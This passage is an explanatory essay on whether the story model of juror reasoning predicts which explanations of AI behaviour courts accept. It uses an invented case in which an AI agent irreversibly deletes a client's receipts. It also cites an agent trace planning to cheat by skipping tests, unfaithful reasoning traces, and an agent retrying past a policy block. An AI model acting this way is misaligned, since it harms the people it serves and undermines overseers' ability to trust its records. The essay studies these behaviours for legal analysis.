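# Does the story model of juror reasoning predict which AI explanations courts accept?

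## The story model and the experiments behind it

The story model is a psychological theory of how jurors reach their verdicts. The American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed it from about 1980 onwards, mainly by studying how ordinary people judge a murder trial. They proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a narrative of what happened and why, then look for the verdict that fits it best, rather than tallying the evidence item by item. Troop (2023), in *Jury Decision-Making*, calls it the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

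The defendants in that research were people and, later, companies. A lawsuit or prosecution can also depend on why an AI system acted as it did, such as why a car did not brake or why a chatbot gave certain advice. The parties then offer the court explanations, which may come from the system's logs, from text the system generated before or after the event, or from an analyst's reconstruction of its behaviour. The question is whether the story model predicts which of these explanations courts accept.

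"Accept" can mean three things. A judge admits an explanation by letting the jury hear it. Jurors believe an explanation when they think it is what happened. A court adopts it as fact when a verdict or written judgment is based on it. An explanation can be accepted in one sense but not the next. Jurors may hear an expert and disbelieve her, and a juror may believe the prosecution's account but still vote to acquit because she is less sure of it than the law requires.

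In a jury trial, the judge rules on which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law, while the jury decides what happened and whether it meets the law's definition of, say, murder or negligence. In a trial without a jury, the judge does all of this. Whoever decides what happened is called the fact-finder, and the standard of proof sets how sure the fact-finder must be. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, so an observer can rarely tell from the verdict alone which account of events the jurors adopted. A judge who sits without a jury normally sets out findings of fact in writing.

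The story model concerns belief, and the step from belief to verdict. It contains no account of how judges decide what to admit.

### From evidence to verdict

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, describe why it is hard to work out what happened from trial evidence. There is a lot of it, often several days' worth. Witnesses present it in an order that has little to do with the order of events. It has gaps, especially about people's motives, and one statement may mean little until the juror has heard several others. Their central hypothesis is that jurors cope by summarizing the evidence as a story, then decide based on that story rather than on the evidence itself.

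The process has three stages, which Pennington and Hastie also describe for legal readers in *A Cognitive Theory of Juror Decision Making* (1991). In the first, the juror builds a story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what a complete story contains. The psychologists call these expectations an episode schema, a mental template for human action that causally links initiating events, goals, actions, consequences and accompanying states (such as fear or drunkenness). An episode can contain smaller episodes, so the whole story forms a hierarchy with the gist of what happened at the top. When part of the template is empty, the juror notices that something is missing and usually fills the gap by inference.

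In an example from Troop, X is on trial for murdering Y. The prosecution's story is that X was in financial difficulties and killed Y for an inheritance. The money troubles are the initiating event, the inheritance is the goal, the killing is the action, and Y's death is the consequence. Even if no witness heard X mention the will, jurors can infer the goal, because a person in debt has an obvious reason to want an inheritance. The defence answers that Z framed X to get the inheritance, because a murderer cannot inherit from the victim and Z is next in line.

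The theory centers on how the juror chooses between two such stories. In their 1996 essay *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington say that two principles, coverage and coherence, govern whether a juror accepts a story, and that a third, uniqueness, affects the juror's confidence in it.

Coverage is the extent to which a story accounts for the evidence at trial. Suppose a neighbour saw X's car outside Y's house on the night of the crime, and the police found Z's fingerprints on the weapon. The prosecution's story accounts for the car but not the fingerprints, while the defence's story does the reverse. Coverage seems to be a later addition to the theory, since it does not appear in the 1987 paper and Troop takes it from the 1991 article.

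Coherence combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. A consistent story contradicts neither itself nor any evidence the juror believes, so a reliable record of X in another city that night would make the prosecution's account inconsistent. A plausible story matches what the juror knows about how such things usually happen, so plausibility varies with the juror's experience. A complete story has all its parts, joined by motives, plans and intentions. A story that leaves many of these links to coincidence is less complete and less convincing.

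Uniqueness is the absence of a coherent rival story. If a juror finds that X's greed and Z's plot both make coherent stories, she will have less confidence in either.

In the second stage the juror learns the possible verdicts, normally from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. The material is abstract, and the juror has only one chance to learn it. The psychologists hypothesize that jurors remember each verdict as a list of required features: identity, mental state, circumstances and actions. Jurors' existing ideas about crimes interfere with this learning. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, give kidnapping as an example. Many jurors take the word to mean a child, a ransom note and a money drop, and jurors convict less often when a crime that is technically kidnapping doesn't match that idea.

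The third stage is the verdict match, in which the juror compares the accepted story with each list. For example, the juror might have to decide whether "pinned against a wall", in the story, is close enough to "unable to escape", in the law of self-defence. The closeness of the best match is called its goodness of fit, and a poor fit lowers confidence in the verdict even when the story is good. The juror also applies the standard of proof at this stage, and should default to not guilty if events in the story do not satisfy every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

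Pennington and Hastie argue that the comparison is made easier by the close match between the main categories of the criminal law and the parts of an episode. It can still go wrong. One self-defence instruction in their research required the defendant to have exhausted all means of avoiding combat. Hastie and Pennington report that jurors interpreted this by imagining what the man ought to have done before the fatal fight. The story they imagined frequently led them to misread the law and conclude that he should never have been at the scene, and so had lost the right to claim self-defence.

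### The experiments

The evidence for the model comes from mock jurors, people who read, hear or watch a case and give a verdict with no legal force. The main studies used versions of one real trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*. Johnson had killed a man named Caldwell in a fight at a bar.

The research began with interviews. In an early report, *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning*, Pennington and Hastie (1980) describe showing sixty people from a Boston jury pool a three-hour filmed re-enactment of the trial. Each person then chose a verdict alone and talked aloud about the case, and the researchers mapped the events and goals they described. The report contrasts the maps of two jurors, which contain the same episodes: Caldwell threatens Johnson in the bar, Johnson is at home, he takes a knife, and he returns to the bar. The first juror, who was firm on first-degree murder, believed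 that the threat humiliated Johnson, who planned revenge, fetched his knife and went back to find Caldwell. The second juror, who was just as firm on self-defence, believed that the threat frightened Johnson and that he meant to stay at home out of trouble until a friend suggested going for a drink. In this juror's account, Johnson took the knife to scare Caldwell off if need be.

The jurors largely supplied the goals in these stories themselves. In the researchers' reconstruction, the first juror reasoned that Johnson would never have gone back to the same place unless he was looking for revenge, and that because he did go back, he was looking for revenge. The juror supported the first premise by analogy, reasoning that he or she would not have gone back for any other reason after being threatened with a razor.

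The full study, Pennington and Hastie's *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), confirmed that jurors represented the evidence as stories and that jurors who chose different verdicts had different stories. Jurors who convicted and jurors who acquitted understood the verdict categories and applied the standard of proof in much the same way, so their disagreement was about what had happened.

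A science column, the Geophysical Institute's *Psychology in the Jury Room*, reports that in this research, 45% of the events jurors cited as grounds for their decisions had not appeared in the testimony. Yet the jurors had listened well, collectively recalling 93% of the facts in the case, although pooled recall is weaker evidence of how much any one juror remembered. The column also describes how jurors drew on their own lives when the testimony did not settle whether Johnson had gone home for the knife or had carried it all evening. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that he had gone home for it, which suggests premeditation. Working-class jurors more readily accepted that a man might routinely carry a knife.

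People interviewed about a verdict may well explain it with a story even if they had none in mind when they decided. So in the first of two experiments published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie tested jurors' memory instead. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), participants read 119 short statements from the trial, such as "Johnson laughed at Caldwell", gave a verdict, and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty recognised more statements from the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember more statements that had never been in the evidence but followed from that story. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. The false memories matter most, because a juror who stored the evidence as a plain list would have no reason to make errors in this pattern.

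That left the direction of cause open, because a juror could pick a verdict on instinct and then build a story to justify it. The second experiment addressed this by making one story easier to build than the other. Pennington and Hastie played 130 college students a recording of a hundred sentences of evidence, fifty for the prosecution and then fifty for the defence. They arranged each side's sentences either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. The students then chose between guilty of murder and not guilty. The share who chose guilty was as follows.

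| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the guilty rate by 15 points in one comparison and 28 in the other, while doing the same for the defence's evidence lowered it by 19 and 32. When both sides used the same kind of order, the advantages roughly cancelled. A model with a separate effect for each side's order fit the four guilty rates well (chi-squared 0.42, p > 0.80). The groups were small, about thirty students each if the split was even, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

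Changing only the order of the sentences turned a minority for conviction into a large majority. This is the best evidence that story construction influences verdicts, but it does not support every part of the model. Every student heard the same hundred sentences, so the experiment did not vary how much evidence there was for a story to cover. Chronological order also makes any material easier to follow, which might help the side whose evidence is presented that way even if jurors do not construct stories.

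The principle of uniqueness implies that two strong rival stories should make a juror less confident. Students' judgments of how strong one side's case was fit this principle, because they also depended on the order of the other side's evidence. But the students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the rest, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie acknowledged that they had not predicted this, and took it as a further sign that the strength of the alternative story matters. Even so, the result fits the principle of uniqueness poorly. Perhaps the students were confident because they felt they had understood the case, not because they had ruled out the other story.

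In 1992 Pennington and Hastie published three more experiments. The first again varied how easily jurors could construct a story, this time in a case that included evidence about whether to trust a source. Ease of construction changed the verdicts and how much effect this credibility evidence had. Jurors remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions, which rules out one rival explanation of the order experiment, that a well-ordered case wins because jurors remember more of it.

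The second and third experiments varied how participants were asked for their judgments. Some gave one global judgment at the end of the case, and these judgments followed the story model rather than the two kinds of formula that rival theories use. In those formulas, a juror keeps a running estimate of guilt and revises it with each item of evidence, either by the rules of probability or by a simple weighted adjustment. Other participants gave a judgment after each block of evidence, and the weighted adjustment described their judgments well. People can evidently reason either way, depending on the task. A real jury gives its verdict once, after all the evidence, which is much closer to the condition that favours stories. Completeness also influenced decisions more in the conditions where participants were more likely to construct stories, as one would expect if completeness is a property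 of stories and not of separate items.

Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that previewed the prosecution's story, and 40% after one that previewed the defence's. He also writes that a weak defence story is worse than none. In his own data, 48 to 54% convicted when the defence told a weak story and 42 to 45% when it told none, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Other researchers have since obtained a similar result, according to Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, so the claim may be right, but it has less support than the finding about opening statements.

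### Where the model stops

Hastie and Pennington acknowledged to an audience of judges that their research rested mostly on criminal trials, with case materials chosen to be typical. They had not studied extremely violent crimes, racially or politically charged ones, or other cases that provoke prejudice and strong emotion. Nearly all their mock jurors reasoned by forming an explanation, but a few did not appear to go through every step. They had observed judges only in a pilot study of four.

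The theory's purpose sets other limits on where it applies. In their chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, Pennington and Hastie do not expect people to build explanations when they weigh a few independent facts on a single scale, or when an expert recognises a familiar pattern at once. They also do not expect every explanation to be a story. An engineer's model of an electrical circuit is a causal explanation too, but it is not structured like a narrative about people with goals. This matters for technical evidence because an engineer may explain a failure without mentioning anyone's intentions, and jurors who think in episodes will then have to find the goals elsewhere or do without them.

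Hastie asked twenty students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. The cases included an assault at a poorly guarded shopping mall and a failed boat recall. Fifteen students relied mainly on a narrative, three relied on the legal elements, and two fitted no category. The students attributed a motive to the corporate defendants, most often greed. Twelve considered whether the company's conduct had caused the harm. Seven of those used a counterfactual without being instructed to, which means they considered what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as whether the assault would still have taken place if the mall had had more guards.

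So the first stage of the model seems to carry over to civil cases, at least for a small group of students. The later stages look weaker, since only one of the twenty students fully considered all the legal elements that the judge's instructions required for liability. The law requires jurors to match their story to a verdict carefully, and Hastie accordingly treats the full sequence as a framework, with a typical juror carrying out some parts of it.

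The model also describes individual jurors before deliberation. Troop considers this one of the model's unresolved issues, since jurors argue with one another and can change the result. In the film *12 Angry Men*, for example, a jury that stands at eleven to one for conviction eventually acquits unanimously. *Stories from the jury room*, a study of jurors' talk, suggests that jurors build a "master narrative" together and base their verdict on it. If so, stories matter during deliberation too, but the experiments above do not show whose story prevails. They measure what individuals believe and how they would vote, not what a court adopts as fact.

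### What "predict" means

In 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, a former football star, of murdering his ex-wife Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. Hastie and Pennington used the case to ask what their theory was good for and why it had not forecast the verdict. They answered that it would have done so with the right inputs. They compared the problem to predicting whether a crystal goblet will shatter when thrown against a wall. Physicists would first need to know the goblet's composition and structure, the force and direction of the throw, and what the wall was made of, and even then they would give only a probability. Forecasting a verdict likewise requires information about the jurors, the evidence and the other circumstances of the trial. Hastie and Pennington had only sketchy information of this kind for the Simpson jury, and they offered their analysis as an interpretation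 after the fact.

The interpretation is persuasive in places. The prosecution told a single story that ran from jealous rage to murder. The defence offered at least two others, in which racist police officers planted evidence or a careless laboratory contaminated it, and either could explain much of the physical evidence without Simpson's guilt. Jurors gave weight to evidence only if it had a place in their story. Several set aside the history of domestic violence, for instance, because they saw no motive linking it to the killings. Hastie and Pennington also thought the planted-evidence story was more plausible to African American jurors, who knew of more cases of police misconduct, many first-hand.

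Some jurors said they believed Simpson was involved in the murders in some way but had enough reasonable doubt to acquit. Their verdict therefore depended on the standard of proof as well as on what they believed.

The weakness of this evidence is that the jurors' explanations come from interviews and a book after the trial. People who have just given a controversial verdict have good reason to produce a coherent account of it. The two psychologists ran their order experiment in the laboratory because such accounts cannot show what caused a decision. The same theory could also have explained a conviction, by the coherence of the prosecution's time line and the many coincidences that the defence had to assume.

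The story model can predict how one way of presenting a case will compare with another. If the evidence stays the same and one side presents its case in story order, that side should win more often, and the experiments support this. Hastie and Pennington make the same type of claim when they say that a jury with more white members would have been more likely to convict Simpson. Predicting a single verdict is much harder. Hastie calls his own advice to trial lawyers untested conjecture, since he has never had the chance to apply the model throughout an entire trial. To predict whether a particular jury would believe a particular explanation of an AI system's conduct, a forecaster would need to know what those jurors already thought such systems do, what other evidence they would hear, and what story the other side had ready.

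## What AI systems leave behind after an incident, and which parts of a story it fills

Much of the material a lawyer can use to tell a story about an AI system is text and data that software produced at the time of the incident. Analysts, or the system itself, produce the rest later.

The deleted-files case is an invented incident. A bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent, which is a language model with access to software tools. The agent can read the firm's messages and move or delete files on its shared drive. One Friday at 16:52, the office manager sends it a message about a customer, a bakery called Hartley's: "We're finished with Hartley's for this year. Please clear out the old files before Monday." At 16:54 the agent deletes the bakery's whole folder, including the only copies of six years of receipts. The manager later says she meant last year's rough drafts. The bakery sues the firm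 and the company that supplied the agent.

Most of this fits the episode schema easily. The manager's message is the initiating event, the deletion is the action, and the loss of the receipts is the consequence. The accompanying states include the agent's permission to delete files and the lack of a backup. The manager can testify to her goal, but it is much less clear what belongs in the schema as the agent's goal.

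### Records made while the system runs

Ordinary code writes an entry in an activity log whenever the system receives, produces or does something. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the records of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps. They gave it tasks and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. Each use of a tool left two entries, one with the tool's name and the exact instructions it received, and another with the output, the time and whether an error had occurred.

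In the deleted-files case, such a pair would show a delete command, the name of the bakery's folder and a successful result at 16:54. That establishes the action and its immediate effect, but the firm or the bakery would still have to prove that the receipts existed nowhere else. For a car, the equivalent record is telemetry, meaning the speed, braking and sensor readings that the vehicle stores or transmits automatically.

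The chat transcript records the initiating event in the sender's exact words. OpenClaw keeps each session's messages, reasoning and tool use in one file, which Gruber and Hilgert consider the richest single source in the system. Telegram messages come with the sender's name, account number and the time.

Such a file is easy to misread. It can contain more than the user saw. With some models, the assistant displays only the final answer, so a warning in the intermediate text may never have reached the manager. The agent can also give part of a job to a temporary helper, called a subagent, whose transcript labels the agent's instruction as a user's message. If the agent had told a subagent to delete everything in the folder, someone who read only that transcript could think the manager had given the order.

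Even a perfect transcript leaves open what the manager meant by "old files", because the phrase is vague. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists unclear requests among the causes of incidents. It contrasts a request for "a concise summary", which different people will interpret differently, with a request for a summary in three sentences.

The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, is the record that comes closest to filling the agent's goal slot. According to Gruber and Hilgert, a trace can show how the agent interpreted a request, what other actions it considered and why it picked the tool it used. Suppose the trace from that Friday reads: "The firm has finished with this customer, so the whole folder is old. Deleting it will complete the request." A juror would find a belief and a goal there, already in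 the form a story needs. In an evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent's trace laid out a plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass.

A trace can still be incomplete or misleading. OpenClaw stores only what the model's provider sends, and Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send a summary of the reasoning and encrypt or withhold the full text. They judged the summaries from one Gemini model to be insightful and comprehensive, but an investigator sees only what the provider chose to release. Both papers also warn that traces are sometimes unfaithful, meaning that they do not report what actually produced the behaviour.

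*Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, reports that attributing a goal to an agent halfway through a task helps researchers predict what it will do in the second half. But when researchers read the trace, they often struggle to establish whether the agent held a specific belief at a given moment or acted intentionally. Lawyers reading the same trace will have the same difficulty, and they will disagree about it in front of a jury.

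Ezell and colleagues offer a way to be more precise about what went wrong. They sort an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and add that these labels do not imply human-like mental states. All four are possible in the deleted-files case:

- The agent never registered that the folder contained original receipts.
- It registered them but treated "old" as covering everything.
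- It identified a risk of losing originals and still selected deletion over moving the files to an archive.
- It set out to delete one subfolder and issued a command that named the wrong one.

The log entry at 16:54 would be the same in all four versions. A jury would probably judge the third far worse than the fourth, but only the reasoning trace, if it is complete and faithful, could provide direct evidence of which of the two happened.

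### Explanations made afterwards

The simplest way to fill the goal slot is to ask the agent why it acted as it did. The model generates this self-account in the same way as any other reply, from the text in its context at that moment. The account will probably be fluent and include a reason, but that reason may not be what led to the action.

Courts are used to asking people for their reasons after the event. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that a doctor who wrote down no reasons for a diagnosis can still provide them when a patient sues. An AI system stores nothing about its decisions unless its designers make it do so. If nobody kept a trace of a decision, the system has no record of its original reasoning to draw on when it is later asked to explain itself.

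Analysts can instead use attributions and counterfactuals. An attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and a counterfactual identifies a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that neither requires inspecting the system's internals. To test whether race influenced a loan decision, an analyst can resubmit the application with only the race changed. In the deleted-files case, an analyst could replace "old files" with "old drafts" and count how often the agent still deletes the whole folder. A large drop would be good evidence that the wording helped cause the deletion, but it wouldn't identify a goal behind it.

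A rerun feeds the logged inputs back into the system to see whether it does the same thing again. According to Ezell and colleagues, this requires the complete inputs, the same version of the model, the same settings (including those that control randomness), the code that connects the model to its tools, and the same software environment. Gruber and Hilgert could not get the agent OpenClaw to behave identically across runs, even when they fixed everything under their control. Agents like it therefore lack the reproducibility that Doshi-Velez and colleagues counted in 2017 among the strengths of AI systems compared with human witnesses. A rerun can show what the agent tends to do with such a message, which is weaker than showing what it did on Friday.

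| Material | When it arises | What it can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log, telemetry | During the event | Actions, times, immediate consequences, some states | Why the system acted |
| Chat transcript | During the event | Initiating event | What the sender meant |
| Reasoning trace | During the event | A possible goal and belief | Whether the text is complete and faithful |
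| Self-account | Afterwards, on request | A goal, stated as a reason | Whether it is faithful, and what it draws on |
| Attribution or counterfactual | Afterwards, by an analyst | A causal link from input to output | Any goal, and whether the harm would still have occurred |
| Rerun | Afterwards, by an analyst | How often the same input leads to the same action | What happened on the one occasion at issue |

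Software often records actions, times and consequences well, but the goal is either missing or filled in with text whose value as evidence is uncertain. Gruber and Hilgert divide their method similarly. They first assemble a factual record of what the agent did and when, without trying to explain why. They then link those actions to causes and responsible people, a step they treat as interpretation.

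Trials of people have the same gap. The jurors in the Johnson study had to decide for themselves whether the defendant wanted revenge. But an AI agent's trace or self-account gives jurors a stated goal, in plain language and apparently from the actor itself. The story model implies that this text will persuade jurors because it completes the episode, whether or not it is faithful.

### What has to survive

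The better-recorded parts of the story are available only if someone kept the records. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes running logs more than 24 hours old when it starts. If the bookkeeping firm restarts its agent on Monday morning to find out what went wrong, it destroys Friday's log. The transcript is more likely to survive, since deleting a session only renames the file. But investigators need both, because a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may indicate that someone has tampered with the transcript.

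The agent's circumstances when it acted, which are part of the accompanying states, are harder to recover. A language model responds to everything in its context window, the text available to it at that point. For OpenClaw, this includes instructions, notes from earlier conversations and facts about the user, and the software doesn't permanently store the combined text. Gruber and Hilgert could partly rebuild it from the transcript where the agent itself had read or edited the notes, but the transcript didn't record changes that a person made directly in those files. If an old note told the agent that the firm never keeps files for finished customers, and someone has since edited that note, the fact that would explain the deletion may be gone.

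The model's developer holds some of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored unless the law required it. A customer who discovers a loss after two months could easily be too late to obtain the records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records for an initial period, and for longer when the use is riskier, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts. They also recommend keeping a history of changes to each system and details of the state of any tool before, during and after the agent used it.

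More logging is not enough if the log still omits steps an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for an audit that can withstand challenge. An auditor must be able to recover from the record what the agent did, the sequence of steps around it, whether it complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible. The record must also be protected against undetected changes. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email containing information it should have withheld. The log shows the query and the email, but omits that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent tried again with different content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the policy.

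People would infer a goal from blocked attempts, retries and approvals, but Nian and colleagues find that current tools rarely represent these as distinct steps. The record of actions can therefore be complete while the evidence about motive is missing, which compounds the problem with the goal slot.

They also prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent broke it, however many events the log includes. Suppose the bookkeeping firm requires the manager to approve every deletion. If the log has no field for approvals, the lack of an approval on Friday may mean that she never gave one or that the software never recorded approvals. Jurors may well choose one of these explanations without evidence.

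Even fewer systems protect their logs against alteration. Software can link log entries mathematically, so that changing one visibly breaks the links after it, or can sign them digitally. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed did anything of the kind. Delay is a weak reason to avoid signing, at least. In one system they describe, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That program was still less reliable at recording the full chain of people and agents behind an action than at recording the component that carried it out.

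Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention that courts can respond to missing evidence by drawing inferences against the party that could have provided it, or by imposing liability for unreasonable record-keeping. A gap in the log can therefore become part of the story about the company that left it.

### Explaining a model and explaining an event

Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish two uses of the word "explanation". The first describes the general rules an AI system follows to make decisions, as a recipe explains how to bake a cake. The second gives the reasons for one particular outcome, and is the kind usually sought in law.

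Even a correct explanation of one output supplies only one part of the story of an event. An analyst might establish that the word "old" influenced the agent's delete command more than any other word. That finding doesn't show why the firm had no backup, whether the manager saw a warning, or who gave the agent permission to delete originals. It also doesn't show that the bakery would still have its receipts if the agent had done something else.

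Counterfactual explanations are limited because their definition does not refer to a time, a person's conduct or a harm. Let f be the model, x the input it received and y the output it gave. To explain why the model did not give a different output, y′, the analyst looks for the input x′ closest to x that satisfies f(x′) = y′. The explanation is the difference between x and x′.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), a small study, suggests how judges react to explanations of this sort. The researchers interviewed eight sitting US state court judges, who thought aloud as they decided whether to release invented defendants before trial. The judges saw a report from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool they already used at work. The tool calculates risk scores from a defendant's age, pending charge and criminal history, and a separate table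 converts the scores into a recommendation. After each decision, the researchers showed the judge single changes to the defendant's details, such as one more missed court date, that would have altered the recommendation, and asked whether the judge wanted to reconsider.

At first the judges took the changes as real. They thought the defendant had missed another court date or had another pending charge, and some were baffled that the same person seemed to have become both more and less risky. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them. The researchers then trained a second group of four judges on what the counterfactuals meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the counterfactuals correctly beforehand, but they still responded as the first group had. One judge did say that a large jump in the recommendation after a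 single small change would raise doubts about the tool.

Judges are used to counterfactuals. In a negligence case, they ask whether the claimant would still have suffered harm if the defendant had acted more reasonably. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that this training caused the judges' trouble with the counterfactuals in their study. A legal counterfactual changes something that a party did, whereas the ones in the study changed fixed facts about the defendant to show how the model worked. A judge wouldn't normally ask whether the victim would have escaped injury if the defendant had had a different past.

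That is a hypothesis, and the study did not test it against alternatives. The study had only eight judges, and they were predicting a defendant's behaviour rather than finding out what had already happened. If the hypothesis is right, judges in the deleted-files case may see no use for a counterfactual about the model's sensitivity, such as "If the folder had held 10% fewer files, the model would have asked for confirmation." "If the supplier had required confirmation before every deletion, the manager would have stopped this one" is about what a party could have done, and it fits into a story because it connects a choice to the loss. Hastie's students used counterfactuals of this second type without prompting when they discussed whether better security would have prevented an assault.

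Later research has studied other legal professionals. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to examine whether legal scholars understood and trusted several kinds of explanation for automated decisions, what they found missing, and whether they thought the explanations complied with European data protection law. An explanation can comply with a legal duty to inform the person affected and still leave a fact-finder unsure what happened.

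### Whether people supply the goal themselves

If the records don't show the system's goal, jurors might supply one themselves. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of everyday explanation, which suggests how. In this theory, people first decide whether behaviour was intentional. They explain intentional acts mainly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires behind them, and sometimes by whatever made the act succeed. They explain unintentional behaviour by a plain cause. In the deleted-files case, "it wanted to finish the job and thought the folder was no longer needed" is a reason, "it had permission to delete" is an enabling factor, and "a bug selected the wrong folder" is a plain cause.

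A juror can complete the story in two ways. She can treat the deletion as intentional and attribute a goal to the agent. If she treats it as a malfunction instead, the story needs no goal for the agent, and she can look for motives in the firm or the supplier, much as Hastie's students found greed in corporate defendants.

Maartje de Graaf and Malle analysed people's verbal explanations of robot behaviour in a 2019 study. That study and a related one indicate that people spontaneously explain robots with the same concepts of belief and desire that they apply to humans, according to Thellman and de Graaf in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*.

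People sometimes attribute beliefs to a machine that its design does not justify. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person tried to trick a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. A minority of viewers (19%) explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although such robots arguably have no working model of other minds. Those viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation task.

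The most useful experiment for trials is in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). In it, 54 people watched 14 short driving scenarios and explained what one of the vehicles did, and another 382 people rated the explanations. The participants referred to mental states as often for autonomous vehicles as for human drivers. The raters judged explanations in terms of purpose to be significantly better than counterfactual ones, and how purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of its perceived quality and trustworthiness. The instructions may partly explain the references to mental states, since one version asked people to explain how the car's actions served "its goal", but the raters' preference is harder to explain that way.

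In earlier experiments, people had preferred counterfactual explanations. In one that Gyevnar and colleagues describe, people were more satisfied when a program that checked drivers' alcohol levels gave a counterfactual explanation ("if the person had drunk 3 units") than when it gave a causal one. They suspect that the difference lies in the system, because people tend to explain a car's actions in traffic by their purpose, but not the output of a program that applies a simple limit. An office agent that reads messages and chooses tools seems closer to the car.

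They also show that a counterfactual can convey an action's purpose if it supposes that the action didn't happen. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives the trigger for the stop, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" gives its purpose. An expert witness who has only counterfactuals would probably do better with the second form, provided the evidence supports it.

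In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the human-like explanations that participants expected from robots mostly cited what the robot perceived, wanted or thought. Very few cited a feeling or a choice, and only two explicitly mentioned an alternative action. Jurors with similar expectations could easily accept that the agent "thought" the folder was no longer needed. They might find it stranger that the agent chose deletion over archiving, but a story of recklessness would have to include that choice.

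*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and people who used it more often attributed more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared portrayals of language models as machines, tools and companions, and asked participants to rate the models on 40 capacities, including the ability to have intentions. As its title indicates, the companion portrayal changed the ratings. A supplier that has advertised its agent as a thoughtful colleague may therefore find it harder to persuade jurors that the deletion was just a malfunction.

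None of these participants were jurors, and no opposing lawyer offered them a different goal for the same behaviour. The studies make it likely that jurors will fill in the agent's part of the story, but they don't show which goal jurors will choose. It is also unclear how literally people mean these explanations. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, observes that someone can explain a robot's behaviour by its beliefs and desires without thinking it really has them, and that few experiments have asked people which they mean. A juror who says that the agent "wanted" to clear the drive may be using shorthand. That is enough for her to follow the events of that Friday, but she may hesitate if she then has to decide whether anyone actually intended the loss.

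## Which AI evidence the judge lets the fact-finder hear

Jurors can build a story only from evidence that the judge lets them hear. The story model describes how they reason after that decision, so it doesn't account for explanations that the judge excludes, even those with an excellent narrative.

In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane and rail accidents and some car crashes, and its final report states a probable cause. That report is often the fullest causal account available, but a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), forbids the parties to use any part of it in a damages suit over the accident. The Board's regulations apply the ban to the report containing its conclusions and allow the parties to use its investigators' separate factual reports. The jury can therefore hear the measurements and timings, but the lawyers and their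 experts must supply the story that connects them.

Courts apply general tests to most evidence rather than banning it outright. The Federal Rules of Evidence set these tests for federal courts, and most states have similar rules. Suppose the bakery in the deleted-files case wants the jury to hear the log entry that records Friday's deletion and the agent's self-account. When the manager asked the agent on Monday why it had deleted the folder, it replied, "You had finished with Hartley's, so I took 'old files' to mean everything in the folder." The bakery plans to have the manager repeat this reply as a witness.

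### Relevance and authenticity

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The log entry easily meets this test because the bakery has to prove that the agent deleted the folder. The reply probably meets it too, since "any tendency" requires very little, even though the agent generated the reply three days later, perhaps with no record of its reasoning on Friday.

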